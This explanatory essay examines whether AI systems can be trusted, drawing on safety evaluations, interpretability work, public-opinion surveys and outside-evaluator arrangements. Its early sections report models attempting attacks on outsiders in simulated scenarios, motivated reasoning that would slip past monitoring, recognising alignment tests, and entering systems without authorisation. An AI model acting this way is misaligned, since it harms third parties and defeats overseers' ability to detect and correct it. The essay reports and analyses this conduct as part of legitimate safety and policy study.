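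Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably biased towards finishing its assigned task. It often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and all of the clearly invalid ones favoured carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of them, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but they had little information about the model's training and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect. On their account, Mythos 5 is more like an employee who breaks the rules to meet a target than a spy who hides his disloyalty until he gets an opportunity, though the office worker couldn't leave either of them unsupervised.

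They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to complete an attack on outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while no other model exceeded 8 percent. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never tried, but they wrote out different reasoning as they worked. Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If that reasoning reflects why each model held back, GPT-5.5 might attack where attacking is easier.

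Opus 5.5's record is hard to interpret for another reason. In only 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising tests. If they were just better at recognising tests, a clean test record would be no more informative than the last row of the table. Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might have attacked less if it had believed the situation was real.

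### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they act. Researchers can't easily verify that this text reflects what produced the action. Even when it does, a model that reasons its way to a false excuse can mislead readers. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed and analysed itself. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's monitoring would probably not have flagged this behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

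Models are also starting to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In Anthropic's December statement *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The alternative is to look inside the system. A language model calculates with very large sets of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate some of its internal activity into ordinary language, and has found internal "thoughts" that never appear in its output. If such tools worked perfectly, the argument from equal behaviour would be much weaker, because researchers could tell two systems apart without waiting for them to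 behave differently.

Interpretability tools don't work perfectly yet. Lindsey explained that the team had tried for years to understand fully how these models work, but had found this difficult and had now turned to research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

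A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words can produce a fluent but wrong translation, and nobody has an original text to compare it with. Researchers could train a model to have a secret goal and check whether the tool finds it. That would be a useful test, but finding a planted goal wouldn't guarantee that the tool could find one that emerged unintentionally in training.

### Trusting people whose motives are hidden

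One objection is that the argument from equal behaviour sets a standard for AI that no human could meet, since people trust colleagues every day without being able to read their minds. Some specialists also rate today's systems about as highly as people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger ("evhub" online), the Anthropic researcher who later backed Jacob Coxon's warning, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought the choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average person would want would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future systems.

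The arithmetic also applies to people. A bookkeeper who would steal only a very large sum looks honest for years, which is why careful firms require a second signature on large payments. But people can judge a bookkeeper by more than his accounts. They know from long experience what tempts human beings, and they may see him tired, angry or short of money. He also has a career to lose and can go to prison. None of this applies to an AI model, and people's intuitions about what a friendly manner implies may not carry over to it.

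Scale matters too. Suppose a company hires 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being dishonest. About 100 will be, but they will probably steal at different times, and the first few thefts will prompt the company to tighten its controls. If the company runs 1,000 copies of one model that has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal, either all of the copies are disloyal or none are. Disloyal copies could all fail on the same day if they had the same opportunity.

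### Copying and testing

Copying also helps testers, who can put the same model through the same situation many times, changing one fact to see what it does. An employer can't replay the moment before a clerk's theft in this way. Companies can also search far more records of a model's behaviour than a human career could produce. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training, and found four incidents in which Claude had entered outside systems without authorisation. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

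Loyalty can be tested, because a test can make a disloyal system far more likely to misbehave than ordinary use does. If a disloyal system would misbehave in one test out of ten, 50 clean tests raise the office worker's odds that her system is loyal from 9:1 to about 1,750:1. A thousand clean ordinary interactions would raise them much less if a disloyal system misbehaved in only one in 1,000. But if half of all disloyal systems would recognise the tests and pass them, the same 50 results raise her odds only to about 18:1, and more tests of the same kind would hardly help. Testers would do better to make the tests harder to recognise, or to find evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour.

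A test record also describes only one version of a model. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack in 60 percent of the simulated scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. This looked like an improvement, although Mythos 5.1 might just have been better at recognizing tests. A later version could also be worse, and the office worker might not notice if the company replaced the model behind her chatbot.

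### Whether software can be loyal

People who call software loyal may be crediting it with a character it doesn't have. People have done this since the 1960s, when users of ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a therapist, treated it as if it understood them. When a chatbot writes "I'm on your side", it has produced a likely sentence, which isn't evidence of goodwill.

The argument from equal behaviour works without assuming goodwill, because it requires only two systems that behave alike in some circumstances and differently in others. Even very simple software can do that. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. The software had no character, but inspectors who relied on those tests still got the wrong answer. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately, whereas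 a trained model might acquire a similar one without anyone choosing it.

"Character" is more useful if it means a consistent pattern of behaviour, which AI companies try to create. Anthropic's *Alignment*, for example, describes work on an ideal "persona" for Claude. If the persona held everywhere, a user could reasonably infer from a hundred honest conversations how the model would act when working alone on a difficult task. People judge one another this way, though not always correctly. But Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Mythos 5's good answers and bad actions fit that description. The main problem with calling a model loyal may therefore be that its good behaviour in one setting is a weak guide to its behaviour in another, rather than that it has no feelings.

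Calling a model disloyal can also shift blame by leaving out what the people responsible for it did. Anthis and colleagues cite a warning by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the people who cause the harm. In the July incident, Anthropic had trained the model, and AISI had connected it to the internet with some safeguards off. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

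Loyalty also has to be to someone, and a chatbot that always favoured its maker's products would be loyal to the company at the office worker's expense. Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, suggest that benevolence and integrity may matter to people who believe an AI system is at least partly conscious, or who are thinking of the people and organisations behind it. In the 41 studies they reviewed, the public's trust extended beyond the software to the developers, health care providers and institutions responsible for it. A patient wondering whether a diagnostic program is on her side may be thinking of the hospital that bought it.

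## What people rely on when they cannot check for themselves

A patient who can't inspect a diagnostic program has to judge it by other things, such as how well it has served her before, which company made it, or whether a regulator, a scientist or an independent tester has approved it. Each of these gives her some information about the program but can also mislead her.

### Personal experience

People who use a chatbot every day learn how well it does the tasks they give it, but much less about whose interests it serves. If such experience generally built trust, trust should have grown as AI spread.

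Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports its survey with Bentley University, shows that self-reported knowledge of AI and trust in businesses to use it responsibly both rose between 2024 and 2026. The share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 percent. The share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" fell from 31 to 27 percent in the last year, but was still somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024. Knowledge and trust seem to move in opposite directions only if the two-year change in knowledge is compared with the one-year change in trust. People can also feel more knowledgeable because they have read about AI, without having used it more.

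The idea that experience builds trust fits young adults less well. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, and the share with none at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Younger people are also the heaviest users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, reports that 57 percent of those under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older people. Young adults' trust may have fallen for reasons other than use, such as concern about jobs. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 percentage points in the same year.

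Many people use AI without trusting the companies behind it. In Pew's survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots, including 24 percent who used them daily, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. At least 8 percent of adults therefore used chatbots despite lacking that confidence. The overlap is probably much larger, and would be 29 percent if chatbot users lacked confidence as often as adults overall. Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew, quoted in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, said of Americans that "they may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it".

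Usefulness explains much of this. Thirty percent of adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots help their productivity, while 5 percent of adults said chatbots hurt it. The most common uses were searching for information (42 percent of adults) and work tasks (38 percent of employed adults), where people can often check the result or tolerate a mistake. Fewer adults used chatbots for medical advice (20 percent) or emotional support (10 percent).

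People sometimes rely on AI without really deciding to. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots. Someone who reads a summary because it comes first may never have considered whether to trust it. Not using AI is also weak evidence of distrust, because The Next Web reports that 60 percent of people who don't use chatbots cite lack of interest.

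Even if users trust AI more than non-users, use may not be the cause, because trusting people may be more willing to try it. Two sets of surveys allow a rough check. Pew found that the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT rose from 23 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans' average rating of AI scientists' trustworthiness stayed at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 over about the same period. If trying ChatGPT had raised each new user's rating by a full point, the average would have risen by about 0.11, and the samples were large enough to show that. They were too small to show the effect of a quarter-point gain per user.

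Use is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on trust, unless something else lowered trust at the same time. A modest effect is still possible. People may also come to trust a chatbot without thinking better of the scientists who work on AI. To find out, researchers would have to give a randomly chosen group free access to a chatbot for several months and compare their trust with everyone else's.

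### Companies and governments

A company's reputation can justify trust because the company has something to lose. A garage that cheats its customers will lose them once word gets around. But reputation protects customers only if they can discover the cheating and have a better alternative. Chatbot users may never notice when the advice they get favours the chatbot's maker, and the obvious alternatives come from companies that people also distrust.

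In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. In Pew's February survey, 59 percent had little or no confidence in the companies. The difference doesn't show that trust fell during the year, because Quinnipiac asked about the leaders in general and Pew asked about the companies' responsible use of one technology.

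Regulation could help people who trust neither a product nor its maker. Most patients take pills from firms they know little about, partly because a regulator has examined the evidence. This works only if they believe the regulator can and will reject a bad drug. In Pew's survey, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. They had even less confidence in the government than in the companies.

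| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The party figures include people who lean towards each party. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in regulation rose by 20 points, and the share of Republicans fell by nine. Many people therefore seem to judge AI regulation by who is in office. The reversal had already appeared by March 2025, when the new administration had little record on AI. In a Pew survey from that month, cited by The Next Web, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate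 AI.

Democrats may also have been responding to policy. Trump's administration opposed AI regulation, so people who wanted strict rules had good reason to doubt that it would enforce them. Either way, an election can quickly change people's confidence in the regulator, even if the chatbots they use stay the same. The figures for companies moved in the same direction within each party, although the total stayed at 59 percent.

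### Trust transfer in Japan and Britain

Researchers call it trust transfer when people judge an unfamiliar thing by their trust in the people or institutions behind it. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) looked for it in surveys of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in Britain, drawn from online panels in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and used similar scales for the government, university scientists and people in general. They also rated their agreement with "AI scares me" and with eight hopeful statements about AI. The researchers averaged the ratings of the hopeful statements to measure optimism.

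The table shows how much higher or lower trust in AI was for each extra point on a given measure, among people who gave the same answers on the other measures and were similar in age, sex, education, politics and finances.

| One point more of | Trust in AI, Japan | Trust in AI, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in university scientists | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Trust in government | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| Trust in people generally | +0.11 | +0.09 |
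| Optimism about AI | +0.22 | +0.37 |
| Fear of AI | −0.10 | −0.16 |

In both countries, people who trusted institutions and other people more also trusted AI more, as trust transfer predicts. The links with trust in government and in people in general were highly similar in strength in the two countries, but the link with trust in scientists was about two and a half times as strong in Japan, a difference too large to put down to chance. Pickering and colleagues nonetheless describe all these links as highly similar.

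Optimism and fear each predicted trust with the other held constant, so fear is more than a lack of hope. The results also suggest that someone who is both very hopeful and very frightened may still be fairly willing to trust AI. If one Briton scores two points higher than another on both optimism and fear but is otherwise the same, her optimism adds 0.74 points to her expected trust and her fear subtracts 0.32, a net increase of about 0.4 points. In Japan, the net increase would be about 0.2 points.

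The comparison is probably biased in favour of optimism. An average of eight answers is a more reliable measure than a single answer, which tends to make its link with trust look stronger. Some of the eight statements were also about being comfortable with AI in daily life and at work, and being comfortable with AI already involves some trust in it.

Pickering and colleagues say that their data show associations and can't establish causes. People may trust AI because they trust scientists, or they may trust both because they are generally trusting. Some respondents also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make all the trust ratings rise and fall together.

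National averages don't fit the idea of trust transfer well. Britons trusted university scientists more than Japanese respondents did (4.76 against 4.19) and had more trust in people generally, yet they trusted AI much less (2.48 against 3.41). They also trusted government less, but only by half a point. Trust in institutions may help explain which Britons trust AI, but something else must explain most of the gap between the countries. Japanese respondents were more optimistic about AI and less afraid of it.

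Surprisingly, workers in Japan who thought AI would replace their job entirely trusted it slightly more, while in Britain there was no clear link. Pickering and colleagues suggest that in an ageing country short of workers, people may accept automation as a necessity. A simpler possibility is that these workers were rating AI's ability, since the survey asked how much people trusted AI without specifying what they would trust it to do. A worker who thinks AI could do her whole job must think it very capable, and she may have said she trusted it while still dreading the loss of her job.

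### How Americans see AI scientists

Trust in university scientists can support trust in AI only if people connect the two. Universities don't make the chatbots most people use, and Americans view scientists who work on AI less favourably than scientists in general. Walter and colleagues measured both views with 13 items on a scale from 1 to 5, surveying 1,555 adults from a probability panel in February 2024 and 1,716 a year later. The table gives some of the 2025 averages. A higher score is more favourable on every item.

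| What respondents rated | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Benefit to the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Preventing fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

Respondents considered AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists, but the gap was about twice as large for trustworthiness and shared values. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, people doubted AI scientists' ability less than their benevolence and integrity. More evidence that AI works well would do little to reduce doubts about benevolence and integrity.

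Walter and colleagues attributed the negative view of AI scientists mainly to fear of unintended consequences. AI scientists scored lowest on that item, but scientists in general also scored poorly on it. The gap between the two groups was slightly larger on trustworthiness and personal benefit, where AI scientists also scored lower, than on unintended consequences.

Politics mattered surprisingly little to people's views of AI scientists. The difference between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points for AI scientists in 2025, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology and choice of news outlets together explained about 7 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 38 percent for scientists in general. The data on news habits came from March 2023 and were almost two years old, but this was true for both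 groups of scientists. People who followed very different news apparently held similar opinions of AI scientists. That may have changed, because fear of AI had become clearly partisan by September 2026.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators could make up for some of these weaknesses because they have skills that the public lacks, and a company can show them information that it wouldn't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't release information that would help malicious actors or competitors. The company's solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

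Outside evaluators used to have less freedom. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication (METR, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

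Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. The table gives the main terms of three of the arrangements, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

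| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but may require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site with a handful of models; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may request redactions; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
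| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Apollo may explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers employee interviews important because "they help you find your blind spots".

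OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter more than the missing Slack messages. AI companies often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, so the public knows least about them. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public must then trust that committee to act on anything alarming.

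### What redactions do to a report

METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of access and the drawbacks of redaction. On 5 November, METR published two documents about the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that merely repeated the company's position would be unlikely to publish that second judgement.

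METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't follow most of the reasoning, so they have to trust METR.

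Undisclosed redactions would be worse because they would make a clean report less reliable. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have a serious safety problem, and that an evaluator finds 40 of these problems and never raises a false alarm. Sixty companies get a clean report, including the ten whose problems were missed, so 83 percent of companies with a clean report have no problem. If companies could secretly remove half of the findings, 80 would appear to have a clean report, and only about 63 percent of those would have no problem, even though the evaluator had done the same work.

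If evaluators are allowed to say that redactions affected their conclusions, readers can set those 20 doubtful reports aside, and the rest are as reliable as before. METR has this right at Anthropic, and Transluce has it at OpenAI, but the public still doesn't learn what the missing evidence was. Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliamentary committee that covers business and science, was refused the unredacted report by Anthropic and asked for it again in confidence on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that publishing commercial secrets could do harm but saw no reason to withhold them from a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI developers.

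Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest.

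The disagreement METR published in November is some evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism, but it doesn't address the point about authority. Amodei had compared the plan to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR, whose access lasts only as long as Anthropic or some future law allows.

### Whether audits and labels raise trust

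Most Americans support outside checks on AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent favoured requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. The question didn't specify who would write or enforce the standards. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI, so some may have liked the word "independent" because it suggested that neither politicians nor companies would be in charge.

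People may support a test without trusting whoever passes it, just as a passenger may want strict inspections for an airline she would never fly with. Prissé and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think that outside checks could raise trust, because people trusted AI companies more when descriptions made them sound open and communicative. But it is easier to describe a company as open than to open it to inspection, and participants read the descriptions without seeing how the companies behaved.

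An experiment on safety labels would need at least three groups, all reading about the same chatbot. One group would see no label, one would see a label from a demanding audit, and one would see a label from a superficial audit. If both labels raised trust equally, people would be responding to the label regardless of how rigorous the audit was. Companies could then gain trust by paying for the cheaper, superficial audit, and the public would be worse off than with no label.

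Companies want audits both to validate their safety claims and to build trust, but these aims can conflict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate safety claims and that the company also aims to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. A thorough assessment that finds nothing wrong does both, but one that finds a serious fault may destroy trust even though it has tested the safety claims very well.

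### Trust that matches trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that we should aim to match our trust to how trustworthy others are, not simply to raise it. More trust would help someone who refuses a good doctor's advice, but not someone who already trusts a swindler. Lee and See's idea of calibration serves much the same purpose for engineers. Pickering and colleagues warn that misplaced trust can increase harm where oversight is weak, and conclude that policy should maintain trust "only where it is deserved".

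By this standard, a poll about trust isn't good or bad news by itself. The fall in trust that Gallup measured would be an improvement if businesses had been using AI carelessly, but a loss if they had been using it well. Pollsters could learn more by asking people to distinguish between companies or uses with different safety records.

One objection to O'Neill's advice is that it assumes people can find out who is trustworthy, which they can't do with AI. She accepts that nobody can check everything, but argues that those who want trust should provide evidence ordinary people can use, and that publishing masses of information doesn't achieve this if nobody can understand it. A technical report of several hundred pages might satisfy a demand for transparency without helping the patient judge the diagnostic program. The patient would learn more from a short statement of how often the program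 misses a disease, who measured this and who paid them.

For reporters, this means telling readers who checked a claim and what the checker was free to publish. The French technology site Clubic and EconoTimes both covered Anthropic's agreement with METR. Clubic's article, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), added in its headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes wrote in its first sentence that Anthropic could still require redactions. Both were accurate, but someone who saw only the French headline would have been surprised three weeks later to learn how much of the evidence was missing. Reporters who want their readers' trust to be well placed would say in the same story that Anthropic had no veto and that it could require redactions, and would return to the story when the evaluators published.

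O'Neill asks companies to make themselves vulnerable, which is harder than being open. In a 2013 talk she gave the example of the shop where she bought her socks, which would take them back without asking questions. She trusted the shop because this policy made it vulnerable to her. An AI company makes itself vulnerable in a similar way when it gives up its veto over an evaluator's report, since the report may embarrass it. Transluce's agreement is a small example, because Transluce will publish what further access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can draw conclusions from a list of refusals without knowing how a language model works.
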